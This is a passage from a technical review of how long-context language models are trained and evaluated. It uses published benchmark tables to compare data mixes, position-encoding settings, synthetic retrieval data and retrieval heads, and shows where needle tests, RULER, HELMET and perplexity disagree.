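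RULER and HELMET often give similar results for training recipes, even though their results for ProLong differ. Their scores for Jia and colleagues' nine ways of choosing data have a rank correlation of ρ = 0.88, with the same four at the top and the same one at the bottom. Bertsch and colleagues also found a close correlation across their 26 designs. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, both scores fell sharply after fine-tuning on short texts and recovered after fine-tuning on long ones.

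In the first two studies, the researchers varied one thing and held nearly everything else fixed, and in the third they followed the same models through training. ProLong and Llama 3.1, by contrast, differ in their long documents, amount of training and fine-tuning, and Meta never released its fine-tuning data. Any of these differences could help a model on some tasks and hurt it on others. Gao and colleagues give only ProLong's average on RULER, so it isn't clear whether the model lost its 9.4 points on lookups, where it did very well elsewhere, or on chains and counting, which HELMET hardly tests.

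## Training choices that change with the score

Gao and colleagues developed ProLong's recipe in small experiments, changing one training choice at a time. In most of them, they trained the base version of Llama-3-8B on 5 billion tokens in sequences of 64K, fine-tuned it on UltraChat and ran six HELMET tasks at 32K and 64K tokens. They published separate task scores for most of these comparisons, so we can work out what a developer with a narrower test would have chosen.

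JSON lookup is the closest of the six tasks to a needle test, but it is harder than Kamradt's version, on which most of these models would probably have tied at 100. The table shows the best option by each measure. Gao and colleagues report perplexity only for the share of long documents.

| Choice | Best by JSON lookup | Best by perplexity | Best by six-category average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of long text | code | not reported | books and code in equal parts |
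| Attention between unrelated documents | allow it | not reported | block it |
| Share of long documents | a high share before fine-tuning, a lower one after | 100% | 60% |
| Length of training sequences | 512K | not reported | 512K (from four categories) |
| Position setting for 64K training | 8 million | not reported | 8 million |

### Code, books or both

To compare sources of long text, Gao and colleagues used the same mix of short texts for 40% of the tokens and varied the source of the other 60%.

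| Long text | Average | JSON lookup | RAG | Re-ranking | Many-shot learning | Questions about books | Legal summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 50.9 | 84.1 | 53.3 | 28.1 | 67.5 | 35.2 | 37.0 |
| Scientific papers | 51.4 | 90.3 | 51.8 | 28.0 | 68.0 | 33.7 | 36.7 |
| Books | 53.8 | 94.9 | 53.9 | 30.7 | 72.2 | 33.2 | 37.7 |
| Code repositories | 52.3 | 99.2 | 53.8 | 29.0 | 61.2 | 34.7 | 36.2 |
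| Books, code and papers | 53.3 | 98.3 | 53.9 | 29.4 | 66.9 | 35.5 | 35.5 |
| Books and code | 54.6 | 96.0 | 54.9 | 29.4 | 73.9 | 35.7 | 37.9 |

Training on code gives the best lookup score. This may be because a program often defines a name in one file and uses it in another, so a model that predicts code well has to copy exact strings from much earlier in the text. Gao and colleagues also joined each project's files without putting related ones next to each other, which should lengthen the distances between uses of a name. The model trained only on books would probably have had the best perplexity on novels.

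Training on equal parts books and code gives the best average score, 54.6 against 52.3 for code alone. The equal mix scores 3.2 points lower than code alone on lookup but higher on the other five categories, by 12.7 points on many-shot learning, 1.7 on summaries, 1.1 on RAG, 1.0 on questions about books and 0.4 on re-ranking. Many-shot learning accounts for 2.1 of the 2.3-point gain in the average. Without that category, the equal mix averages 50.8 and code alone 50.6, which is effectively a tie.

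So a developer's choice between code and the equal mix depends almost entirely on whether they care about many-shot learning, the category that had the weakest correlations with the rest of HELMET across 35 models. A company whose customers ask questions about documents, and never paste in thousands of labeled examples, would have little reason to prefer the mix.

The choice also depends on the weights. Suppose lookup gets a weight of w and the other five categories share the rest equally. Code trails the equal mix by 16.9 points in total on those five, or 3.38 each, so it wins if

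3.2w > 3.38(1 − w), which gives w > 0.51

HELMET gives exact lookup one-sixth of the total weight, while a developer who relies on a needle test in effect gives it all the weight. Code is the better choice only if exact lookup gets more than half the weight.

Equal weights don't give the categories equal influence. Across the six mixes, lookup scores vary by 15.1 points and many-shot scores by 12.7, while none of the other four categories varies by more than 3.1. Rescaling each category so that the worst mix gets 0 and the best gets 1 can even this out. The equal mix then averages 0.88, books 0.70 and code 0.48. The equal mix wins with either method, which is a good sign, but rescaling magnifies chance differences in the categories where the mixes barely differ.

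### Attention between unrelated documents

Developers usually pack many short documents into each training sequence. They can let the model attend to everything earlier in the sequence, including unrelated documents, or use a mask to block attention between documents.

| | Average | JSON lookup | RAG | Re-ranking | Many-shot learning | Questions about books | Legal summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
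| Attention allowed | 53.6 | 97.4 | 53.6 | 20.4 | 76.6 | 37.2 | 36.3 |
| Attention blocked | 54.6 | 96.0 | 54.9 | 29.4 | 73.9 | 35.7 | 37.9 |

A developer who used only the lookup score would allow the attention, and one who used the average would block it. Again, a single category determines which choice has the higher average. Blocking adds 9.0 points on re-ranking, which raises the average by 1.5 points, while its effects on the other five categories together lower it by almost half a point. Without re-ranking, which rests on a single dataset, allowing the attention would have the higher average, 60.2 to 59.7.

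However, the 1.4-point gap on lookup is small enough to be chance, while the 9.0-point gap on re-ranking almost certainly isn't. Blocking the attention also has benefits unrelated to long inputs. The average on short-input tests was 0.6 points higher with it blocked, and together with a change in how the researchers ordered the batches, blocking it let them train about 12% faster. Ai2's developers also blocked it when they extended the window of their open models, as they describe in *Olmo 3* (2025).

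### How much of the text should be long

Gao and colleagues then varied the share of tokens that came from long documents. They measured perplexity on the last 32K tokens of 64K-token passages from PG19, a collection of old books. Perplexity kept improving as the share rose to 100%, but the six-category average was best at 60% and much worse at 100%. Scores on short-input tests fell steadily as the share rose.

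Some of the improvement in perplexity probably came from practice at predicting books. Half of the long text was books, so raising its share gave the model more of this practice, whether or not it learned to use distant text. Fu and colleagues had seen the same effect when they added books to their training data.

Other developers have chosen different shares of long text. The Olmo 3 team chose 34% because, in an early experiment, a mix with 66% lowered their average on a set of short-input tests by 2.5 points, while a mix with 34% lowered it by 0.8. Math scores still fell during the extension stage, from 59.8 to 54.4 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 69.7 to 61.4 for the 32-billion one.

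Jia and colleagues tested three shares of long text on Qwen2.5-3B, with randomly chosen long documents and no fine-tuning. The HELMET average was 50.7 at 34%, 51.6 at 50% and 50.0 at 66%. These differences are small, and only the first figure is an average over repeated runs. The evidence that 100% is too much is stronger than the evidence for any particular share below that.

### Why perplexity rewards nearby text

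Perplexity counts every token equally, and most tokens don't depend on distant text. Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, measured how much preceding text a model needs to predict the next token. They used passages from news stories, Wikipedia, government reports, meeting transcripts and books, and kept the cases in which a model with the full text predicted the next token correctly and confidently, meaning its top choice was at least 20 percentage points more probable than the runner-up. They then hid everything except the last 32 tokens and restored the earlier text a little at a time until the model was correct and confident again.

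In 75–80% of cases, the model needed at most the last 96 tokens, or roughly 70 words, even for passages of 6,000 to 7,000 tokens from documents used in long-input benchmarks. A model can therefore get most of its predictions right using only one paragraph of preceding text.

Vakilian and colleagues left out tokens that the models got wrong with the full text, and those may include many that depend on distant facts. They also didn't test texts longer than 7,000 tokens. Even when a model is confident with a short passage, the full text can raise the probability it gives the right token, which would lower perplexity. When the researchers instead measured how much text a model needs to produce nearly the same probabilities for all likely next tokens, the models needed more text, especially under a strict definition of "nearly the same".

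But even a modest imbalance can make perplexity misleading. Suppose that 1% of the tokens in a document depend on distant text, and that a new data mix lowers the log-probability the model assigns to each of them by 0.5, which cuts their probability by about 40%. If the same mix raises the log-probability of each of the other tokens by 0.01, the average loss changes by 0.01 × 0.5 − 0.99 × 0.01 = −0.0049. Perplexity improves by about half a percent, although the model has become much worse at using distant text.

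One remedy is to average over only the tokens whose prediction depends on distant text. LongPPL, which Lizhe Fang and colleagues proposed in 2025, compares each token's probability given a long context with its probability given only a short one. In the version that Jia and colleagues use, the short context is the preceding 4K tokens. A token counts as "key" if the long context makes it at least e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable and gives it a probability of at least e⁻² ≈ 0.14. The second condition excludes tokens that are hard to predict even with the long context.

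Bertsch and colleagues found that LongPPL correlated closely with both HELMET and RULER across their 26 model designs. Ordinary perplexity before the extension was a much weaker predictor. It explained at most 39% of the variation in later HELMET scores when measured on Wikipedia text, and between 1% and 20% when measured on academic text and code. The models differed in design rather than in data, so the result doesn't prove that LongPPL can be used to pick the best data mix.

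Perplexity can also mislead developers who use it to choose documents. Jia and colleagues had a separate model score each long document and trained on the 40% that were hardest to predict. The resulting model averaged 47.4 on HELMET, compared with 51.1 when the long documents were chosen at random. Training on documents from the middle of the perplexity range gave 49.6. A document can be hard to predict because it is badly scanned or full of numbers, and neither teaches a model to use text from far back.

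### Before and after fine-tuning

When Gao and colleagues tested the models before fine-tuning, lookup and RAG scores, like perplexity, favored a high share of long documents. After fine-tuning, the lookup and RAG scores fell sharply as that share rose.

Much of the disagreement between perplexity and the six-category average may therefore come from fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues took the average after fine-tuning, but developers normally measure perplexity on the base model. If they did the same, perplexity agreed with two of the retrieval scores taken before fine-tuning. Vakilian and colleagues' result explains why perplexity reveals little about distant text, but it can't explain why a model loses retrieval ability during fine-tuning.

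Gao and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on long text becomes too specialized to be a good starting point for ordinary instruction training. After 5 billion tokens of nothing but 64K-token books and repositories, the model has to adjust to UltraChat's conversations, which average 1,200 tokens and never exceed about 4,100. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

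Fine-tuning can also reveal improvements that don't show up in tests of the base model. During training on Fu and colleagues' data, for example, RAG and re-ranking scores rose steadily when Gao and colleagues fine-tuned the model before testing it, but the rise was unclear or missing when they tested it without fine-tuning. The other reason to test after fine-tuning is that base models fail almost completely at summaries and questions about books, because they don't follow the instructions.

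*LongAttn* (2025), a paper on choosing training documents by the attention patterns they produce, takes nearly the opposite view. It treats retrieval, measured with RULER at 32K tokens, as the best sign of long-context ability before fine-tuning. This is practical, since retrieval is among the few things a base model can do reliably. But in Gao and colleagues' experiment, maximizing the lookup score before fine-tuning would have led to a worse lookup score afterward. Even a developer who cares only about retrieval therefore has reason to test the fine-tuned model.

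Testing after fine-tuning makes the result depend on the fine-tuning data. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned the same ProLong base model on three public collections of short instructions. (The lookup, book and summary scores here come from inputs of 512K tokens.)

| Fine-tuning data | Average | JSON lookup | RAG | Re-ranking | Many-shot learning | Questions about books | Legal summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
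| UltraChat | 55.7 | 65.7 | 58.1 | 38.5 | 80.3 | 49.7 | 42.1 |
| Tulu v2 | 49.1 | 61.5 | 45.4 | 25.1 | 81.8 | 40.4 | 40.3 |
| ShareGPT | 45.2 | 40.5 | 47.5 | 26.7 | 79.6 | 42.7 | 34.4 |

The gap between the best and worst averages is 10.5 points, nearly three times the 3.7-point gap between the best and worst sources of long text. Gao and colleagues used UltraChat as the only instruction set when they compared pretraining data. The data mixes might have ranked differently with another instruction set, but the paper doesn't report a test of this.

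The effect of short instructions also varies between models. UltraChat was enough for ProLong, but *Apertus 1.5* needed an added stage of fine-tuning on long texts to repair the damage from fine-tuning on short ones. It is probably safest to test each candidate after the same fine-tuning that the finished model will get.

### Choices on which the scores agree

Some training choices don't depend on which test is used. Gao and colleagues trained a model on 20 billion tokens at a length of 64K, then continued training it on 4 billion more in sequences of up to either 64K or 512K. They tested both versions on inputs of 64K tokens.

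| Training | JSON lookup | RAG | Re-ranking | Many-shot learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens at 64K | 96.5 | 52.7 | 22.8 | 70.6 |
| 4 billion more at 64K | 95.0 | 56.4 | 28.0 | 78.8 |
| 4 billion more at up to 512K | 98.5 | 56.9 | 32.9 | 79.2 |

The longer sequences won in all four categories, even though the test inputs were no longer than 64K. Gao and colleagues explain this with a simplified model. Suppose that a model has to practice on links that span exactly d tokens, and that such links are equally likely anywhere in a document. A document of length L has L − d + 1 places for a span of d tokens. One document of length nd therefore has nd − d + 1 places, while n separate documents of length d have n between them, so the long document has

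(nd − d + 1) − n = (n − 1)(d − 1)

more. With d at 64K and n at 8, eight separate documents have 8 places for a full-length link and one 512K document has about 459,000. The advantage shrinks quickly for shorter links. For links of 32K tokens the long document has less than twice as many places, and for links of 1K tokens the numbers are almost equal. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions don't hold in practice, since models do generalize from one distance to another.

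Both versions in the comparison were trained on the same number of tokens, but with different amounts of compute. In the full ProLong run, training on 20 billion tokens at 64K took 2,200 GPU hours, while 20 billion at up to 512K took 12,200, more than five times as many. With a fixed compute budget, several times as much training at 64K might give better results.

In this table, the choice of score affects only whether to continue training at 64K. The 4 billion extra tokens lowered the lookup score by 1.5 points but raised the other three scores by 3.7 to 8.2 points, so a developer who watched only lookup would have stopped early.

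Developers would also adjust position encoding the same way whichever score they used. Llama 3 uses the standard method, which encodes position with rotations at different speeds. A setting called the frequency base controls how slow the slowest rotations are. Developers raise it so that the distances between far-apart tokens still resemble those the model was trained on. A common rule multiplies the base by t^(d/(d−2)), where t is the ratio of the new length to the old and d is now the size of each attention head. Going from 8K to 64K gives t = 8, and d is 128 in this model, so the factor is about 8.3 and the original base of 500,000 becomes about 4 million.

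| Frequency base (64K training) | JSON lookup | Many-shot learning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 25.8 | 73.8 | 29.1 |
| 4 million | 81.3 | 76.5 | 48.7 |
| 8 million | 96.0 | 73.9 | 54.6 |

Doubling the rule's suggested value raised the average score by 5.9 points, more than the gap between the best and worst sources of long text. The lookup score was also best at this setting, as were the scores in every other category except many-shot learning, which hardly changed. A lookup test is adequate for choosing between a model that can barely find anything at 64K tokens and one that can find information.

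At a training length of 512K, the lookup test no longer helps in choosing a base. Gao and colleagues tried bases of 64, 128 and 256 million, and the lookup score was 98.8 each time. The averages on the broad suite were also nearly identical, at 57.6, 57.7 and 57.8, so the three settings were probably about equally good.

The best choice of short texts, which make up the remaining 40% of the data, can also depend on which tests are counted. Gao and colleagues' own mix had the highest average on long inputs, 54.6 against 52.0 to 53.0 for three public collections, and on short inputs, 65.5 against 63.0 to 64.8. But its lead on short inputs comes from one test, GSM8K, which consists of math problems. Without that test, the web collection DCLM-Baseline leads by 71.2 to 70.3. Their mix includes 10% web pages about math, so a developer with no interest in math might choose differently.

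### One baseline and one family of models

Gao and colleagues' preferred option has the same six scores in their comparisons of long-text sources, attention and 64K position settings. They evidently trained that model once and used it as the baseline throughout. This saves a lot of computing, but chance errors in the comparisons don't cancel out. If that run happened to score half a point too high, every alternative looked half a point worse than it should have.

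The best and worst of the six sources of long text differ by 3.7 points in average HELMET score. If all six were equally good, and HELMET averages varied between runs as much as they did for Jia and colleagues, the gap would typically be about 1.3 points, so the source does matter. But the equal mix's 0.8-point lead over books alone could easily be chance, and so could the 1.0-point gain from blocking attention between documents. The mix's 2.3-point lead over code is probably real, as are the gains from the position setting.

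Gao and colleagues address the risk of overfitting to their six development tasks by arguing that they never trained on the test data and that using benchmarks to guide development is common practice. Both are true, but neither rules out picking settings that happen to suit one set of questions.

They also name as a limitation that they used only Llama 3 models of about 8 billion parameters. A token budget that looks sufficient for Llama could be far too small for another design. Bertsch and colleagues extended three model designs on 1 billion, 10 billion and 50 billion tokens. Every design improved with more data, but the weakest scored lower after 50 billion tokens than the Llama 3 design did after 1 billion. More reassuringly, when they repeated the extension with a different position method, all three models they tried scored lower but kept the same order.

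### Do newer ways of choosing data help beyond retrieval?

Later studies mostly still use a broad suite, but their gains are still largest on retrieval. Jia and colleagues' best method keeps only documents in which more than 5% of the tokens are key tokens by the LongPPL definition. This rule kept 1.7% of the 3 million long documents in their pool. Scoring the full pool would take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU hours, possibly more than the ProLong training run, so they score only the first half of each 128K span, which is about 2.3 times faster and works nearly as well.

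In the earlier comparison, this method beat a random choice of long documents on both HELMET and RULER, but the gains were very uneven. At 128K tokens, HELMET's recall score rose from 62.8 to 83.5. Re-ranking and RAG rose by about 4 points each and many-shot learning by about 2, while scores on questions about books changed by no more than 1.1 points. Recall therefore accounted for roughly two-thirds of the gain in the HELMET average at that length. On RULER, retrieval improved by about 8 points, but scores on the counting tasks and variable tracking were slightly worse than with a random choice.

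A developer using only a recall test would have picked the right method but expected far too much from it. The test was useful partly because the small model's score of 62.8 left plenty of room for improvement. A stronger model might have scored near 100 with either choice of documents.

Some of the advantage remained after fine-tuning. Jia and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B and Olmo 3-7B and found that selected documents beat randomly chosen ones by 1.1 and 1.7 points on LongBench v2 and by 0.6 and 1.4 points on MRCR. LongBench v2 has 503 questions, so a 1.7-point lead is eight or nine questions. They repeated the evaluation three times but not the training, so their error bars don't include differences between training runs.

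When the gains are smaller, the two benchmarks can disagree about which method is better. The Olmo 3 team filtered documents by how well gzip could compress them, removing the most and least compressible 20%, and found that filters based on LongPPL were no better. Jia and colleagues reproduced a version of this comparison with 6 billion training tokens. The gzip filter led on HELMET by 50.7 to 50.4, and the LongPPL filter led on RULER by 77.9 to 77.5. These differences were noise and gave no reason to prefer either filter, and both filters were slightly worse than random selection. LongPPL helped only when Jia and colleagues used it much more strictly, keeping just the documents with the most key tokens.

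Chance can also change how methods rank within one benchmark. In Jia and colleagues' first run, the gzip filter scored slightly higher on HELMET than asking a language model to judge the documents. Averaged over three runs, the gzip filter scored slightly lower, at 50.1 compared with 50.2.

A perfect needle score is even less useful for comparing recent training recipes. Gao, Wu and colleagues' method, NExtLong, builds long training sequences by placing parts of a short document among similar passages from other documents. Their model found every needle at lengths up to about 500K tokens. Llama-3-8B trained with Fu and colleagues' recipe had also scored 100, though at much shorter lengths, so the useful evidence for NExtLong is its HELMET and RULER scores.

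RULER has become the main guide for some developers. *Mellum2 Technical Report* describes essentially no improvement beyond about 30 billion tokens of long-context training. The Olmo 3 team, who also developed their recipe with RULER, trained for 50 billion tokens on the smaller model and 100 billion on the larger one, and held out HELMET to check the result. They published both scores for several base models. This table shows the larger models' scores on inputs of 65K tokens.

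| Base model | RULER | HELMET |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 88.8 | 43.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 80.7 | 41.7 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 79.7 | 43.2 |
| Apertus 70B | 60.3 | 35.7 |

Mistral's model beats Gemma by 4.2 points on RULER but loses to it by 5.3 on HELMET. Among the eight smaller models, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks at 32K tokens is ρ = 0.74. Llama 3.1 8B is first on RULER but fourth on HELMET. Apertus 8B is last on RULER, about 9 points behind the next model, but beats Olmo 3 7B by 0.1 points on HELMET. These reversals show how hard it is to judge a training recipe by comparing the finished model with its competitors. They don't show that either benchmark would pick the wrong recipe for a given model, because these models differ in much more than their long-context data.

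## Whether training on synthetic retrieval helps other tasks

The recipes so far used existing long documents, such as books and code repositories. Developers can also make long examples artificially, mostly for fine-tuning, because few people will read 100 pages to write one good question. Many of these examples closely resemble needle tests, so training on them should improve a model's needle scores, but it may not improve its answers about real documents.

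### How developers make the examples

An, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context*, cut a 128-token segment out of a news article and had GPT-4 Turbo write a question and answer specific to that segment. They then shuffled the segment together with random segments from other articles to make an input of 4K to 32K tokens, and fine-tuned a model to answer the question from the whole input.

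Such questions are cheap to generate because GPT-4 Turbo reads only 128 tokens to write each one, however long the final input is. As in a needle test, each question depends on a tiny part of the text. About 63% of An and colleagues' 1.75 million examples were of this kind. Another 17% had questions that needed two or more segments scattered through the input. The rest were short questions and ordinary instructions.

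### Evidence that it helps

Xiong, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2024), in *From Artificial Needles to Real Haystacks*, fine-tuned models on prompts with almost no natural language. (This is a different team from the Xiong and colleagues who extended Meta's Llama models.) They trained Mistral 7B on only 350 prompts of about 3,900 tokens each. Each prompt listed 85 small dictionaries of random numbers, and the model had to return the value for a given key. GPT-3.5 Turbo could already do this task almost perfectly, so they trained it on 150 harder prompts, in which each key was a group of numbers and other keys shared some of them.

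They then ran Nelson Liu and colleagues' position test with 20 documents. After training on synthetic retrieval, GPT-3.5 Turbo improved by 10.5% when the answer was in the tenth document. Mistral had been best at finding answers near the start, and it became much better at finding those near the end. Fine-tuning on about as many tokens from the position test itself helped less than the synthetic training did.

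In that experiment, the other 19 documents had nothing to do with the question. When Xiong and colleagues instead used documents that a search program had picked for their relevance, fine-tuning did not significantly improve Mistral's performance, so it would have been of little benefit to someone who pastes search results into a prompt.

An and colleagues fine-tuned a later version of Mistral 7B and tested it on nine tasks from LongBench, a collection of long-input tasks, with inputs of up to 32K tokens. The average score rose from 30.6 to 39.9. Averaged over three datasets each, scores rose from 29.2 to 49.4 on questions that require combining several documents, from 34.4 to 41.7 on questions about long documents, and only from 28.3 to 28.6 on summaries. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, which may have missed some improvement. Still, the training examples were all questions with answers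 in a few segments, and the clear gains were also on questions.

An and colleagues also point out that in a needle test the answer directly follows the words that match the question, which may make it easier to find. They tested the opposite order by giving models a line of Python code and asking them to name the function containing it, whose name comes earlier in the text. InternLM2 7B, which is nearly perfect on needle tests, averaged 50.2. The original Mistral scored 20.3, and the fine-tuned version 83.3.

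### Evidence that it hurts

Gao and colleagues at Princeton tried similar data on ProLong and found no benefit. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write a question about a random chunk of a long document, then paired the question with either the whole document or a shuffled list of its chunks, as in RAG. They also added book summaries built up from summaries of smaller parts. They replaced some of the UltraChat fine-tuning data with this material, and repeated the experiment with Llama-3-70B-Instruct generating the data.

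| Synthetic share of tokens | Writer | JSON lookup (512K) | RAG | Re-ranking | Questions about books (512K) | Six-category average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 65.7 | 58.1 | 38.5 | 49.7 | 55.7 |
| 3% | 8B | 62.0 | 56.4 | 37.9 | 44.8 | 53.5 |
| 3% | 70B | 65.7 | 57.4 | 38.0 | 48.7 | 55.4 |
| 10% | 8B | 70.3 | 55.5 | 36.1 | 41.7 | 53.9 |
| 10% | 70B | 66.3 | 57.0 | 33.4 | 45.3 | 53.6 |
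| 50% | 8B | 45.8 | 48.8 | 18.8 | 42.3 | 43.3 |
| 50% | 70B | 55.8 | 53.9 | 23.5 | 50.7 | 49.7 |

A developer who ran only the lookup test would choose a 10% share of data written by the 8B model, which gained 4.6 points on lookup but lost 1.8 on average. Even the lookup gain may be chance, because the scores show no clear trend as the 8B model's share rises. The lookup score was 65.7 at 0%, 61.5 at 1%, 62.0 at 3%, 70.3 at 10% and 45.8 at 50%. When the 70B model wrote the data, the lookup gain at 10% was only 0.6 points.

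The average loss at 50% synthetic data is too large to be chance with either writer. The losses at small shares are less certain. Gao and colleagues conclude that even 1% hurts, but with the 70B writer the average was 54.2 at 1% and 55.4 at 3%. Adding more synthetic data is unlikely to have undone the harm, so one or both figures are probably off by about a point. No mixture had a higher average than UltraChat alone.

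Gao and colleagues suggest two reasons why earlier studies found gains and they did not:

- The models in earlier studies may have had too little long-context training, so the synthetic data made up for it. ProLong had already trained on 40 billion tokens of mostly long text.
- Companies such as Meta fine-tune on far more short instructions than Gao and colleagues did. That much short text may weaken a model's long-context ability, and some long synthetic data may prevent this.

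They tested neither explanation.

### Retrieval heads

A transformer divides its attention among many separate units called attention heads, each of which gives its own weights to the earlier tokens. Wu and colleagues found that a small set of these, which they named retrieval heads, copy information from distant text into the reply. They located them with needle tests. While the model writes out the needle, a head gets credit for each token that it was weighting most heavily in the input at that moment:

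retrieval score = answer tokens the head pointed to / all tokens in the answer

If the answer has eight tokens and the head points to the right one six times, it scores 0.75.

*Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (Zhao, Yin and Durrett, 2024) uses these scores to study why some synthetic data works better than others. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct to handle 32K-token inputs on three tasks: answering questions from one passage, answering questions that need three facts in sequence, and finding which two of ten documents support a statement. For each task, they compared real training data with several artificial versions. Some used realistic paragraphs, some surrounded the facts with repeated filler, and some were purely symbolic, such as Xiong and colleagues' dictionaries. The table shows F1 scores on the real tasks, where 1 is perfect.

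| Fine-tuning data | One-passage questions | Three-fact questions | Finding supporting documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Symbolic | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Best synthetic version | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Real | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.81 |

Synthetic data nearly matched real data on two tasks but hardly helped on a third, a longer version of the position test that Xiong and colleagues used. Zhao and colleagues point out that Xiong and colleagues used shorter inputs and fewer training examples. The distractors may also matter, because Zhao and colleagues picked them with a search program, and Xiong and colleagues' training hadn't helped against distractors of that kind.

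More realistic training data wasn't always better. On one-passage questions, training on the most realistic version lowered the score from 0.45 to 0.31, while training on a version with made-up names raised it to 0.49. Real names may have let the model answer from general knowledge without learning to read the passage. No way of making the data was best for all three tasks.

On the three-fact questions, the model had 129 heads with a positive retrieval score after training on real data, 112 after training on realistic synthetic data and 74 after training on symbolic data. The 129 included 76% of the heads from realistic synthetic data and 82% of those from symbolic data. By that count, realistic synthetic data covered about two-thirds of the heads that the real task uses, and symbolic data just under half. Across datasets, the closer the retrieval scores were to those from real data, the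 better the model did on the real task.

However, training on dictionaries evidently engaged many of the right heads without teaching the model to use them well on ordinary text. While the dictionary-trained model answered one-passage questions, Zhao and colleagues replaced the outputs of some of its heads with those from a model trained on real data. Replacing the outputs of the heads the two models shared raised the F1 score from 0.48 to 0.73, while doing the same with random heads raised it only to 0.50. The evidence is weaker for three-fact questions, where replacing the shared heads' outputs raised the score from 0.32 to 0.36 and replacing those of random heads raised it to 0.35.

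Different tasks also rely on different heads. Zhao and colleagues used cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists with identical proportions, to compare the lists of retrieval scores. The lists for the two kinds of question had a similarity of 0.84, but those for one-passage questions and finding supporting documents had a similarity of only 0.44. This may be one reason training on questions helps with other questions more than with citing sources.

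A needle test can still help find the attention heads to target in training. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, used one to locate Llama 3.1 8B's retrieval heads. They then trained the model to prefer its normal replies to the worse ones it gave with those heads switched off. The training prompts were ordinary chat requests averaging 64 tokens, yet the model's HELMET average at 128K tokens rose from 46.4 to 48.7. Re-ranking rose from 13.7 to 18.2 and citations from 3.1 to 5.3, but synthetic recall barely changed, from 95.1 to 95.4, so a recall test alone would have shown almost no benefit.

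Only part of the gain came from targeting retrieval heads. Switching off the same number of other heads raised the average to 47.2 and improved summaries slightly more than the main method. On Qwen3-8B at 128K tokens, the main method gained 0.9 points, slightly less than switching off heads at random. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) also suggests that heads are only part of the explanation. At the same total size, models with fewer but wider heads retrieved better, partly because other components, such as the layers between attention steps, adapted better during long-context training.

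### Which tests the developers used

Researchers have used very different tests to judge synthetic data:

- *Bootstrap Your Own Context Length* (2024) used RULER, at lengths up to a million tokens, to judge a recipe that included 69,000 synthetic examples with long inputs.
- *WildLong* (2025) used RULER, a test of chat requests and six of HELMET's seven categories. It left out synthetic recall because it overlaps with RULER's needle task.
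- *Generalizing From Short to Long* (2025) used RULER only in a pilot study, and judged its main results on question answering and summaries from LongBench.

*LongMagpie* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the choice matters. The researchers, who also developed NExtLong, gave a 70-billion-parameter Qwen model a document followed by the marker that opens a user's turn, with no instructions. Because the model had trained on many conversations about documents, it wrote a plausible question and then an answer. The researchers mixed each document with up to ten random ones. They then fine-tuned the same NExtLong base model on a billion tokens from each of several datasets.

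| Fine-tuning data | Type | HELMET | RULER | LongBench v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | short | 60.6 | 83.9 | 30.4 |
| Tulu | short | 61.9 | 87.9 | 28.4 |
| ChatQA | long | 60.2 | 89.8 | 30.8 |
| LongAlign | long | 57.8 | 86.1 | 24.5 |
| LongMagpie | long | 62.1 | 91.2 | 34.4 |

All three long datasets beat UltraChat on RULER, by 2.2 to 7.3 points. Of the three, only LongMagpie beat UltraChat on HELMET, by 1.6 points, and it beat Tulu by just 0.2. LongAlign scored higher than UltraChat on RULER but lower on the other two benchmarks. Researchers who used only RULER could therefore easily conclude that long synthetic data helps, even when its effect on more realistic tasks is small or negative.

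The results also depended on which model wrote the questions, as they had for ProLong. When the researchers used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write them instead, the model trained on those questions scored 59.3 on HELMET, below the UltraChat result, and 87.0 on RULER, still above the UltraChat result.

### Reinforcement learning on hidden questions

Some newer work uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each problem several times and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. The problems have to be hard enough that some attempts fail, so plain needle tests are too easy to be of much use.

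In *LoongRL*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) hid the question as well as the answer. They took questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia passages and padded the input to about 16K tokens with other documents. They then scattered a chain of random 32-character keys through the input, each leading to the next and the last leading to the real question. Other chains lead to decoy questions. The model has to follow the right chain to find the question, then answer it from the documents. Training also included ordinary questions, multi-key needle tasks and math.

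Accuracy on multi-step questions about long inputs rose by 23.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 21.1 for Qwen2.5-14B. The larger model reached 74.2, close to o3-mini's 74.5, and passed every needle test at 128K tokens. These are big gains, but three of the five test datasets (HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA) also supplied training questions. Although the test questions were presumably different, they were of the same type and used documents from the same source.

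In *Beyond Reward Engineering*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three newer Qwen3 models on Wang and colleagues' data and tested them on seven benchmarks. The models' average scores rose by only 2.2 to 4.6 points, and their scores on GraphWalks, the link-following test, hardly changed.

They also made a mix of eight datasets, including needle tasks much harder than Kamradt's. In one, the model has to work out who enjoys fish from a mention that a character loves salmon. In another, it has to find, say, the fourth conversation on a certain topic, as in MRCR. The rest cover combining evidence from several documents and solving math problems whose numbers are scattered through a long text. To see what each type contributed, they trained Qwen3-4B on each alone.

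| Training data | Average of seven benchmarks | LongBench v2 | AA-LCR (reasoning over documents) | GraphWalks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 | 40.6 | 35.3 | 48.7 |
| Retrieval only | 55.8 | 44.8 | 32.3 | 45.9 |
| Combining evidence only | 56.4 | 42.8 | 35.0 | 50.3 |
| Math only | 56.9 | 44.7 | 36.8 | 50.1 |
| All three | 57.6 | 44.6 | 37.3 | 51.3 |

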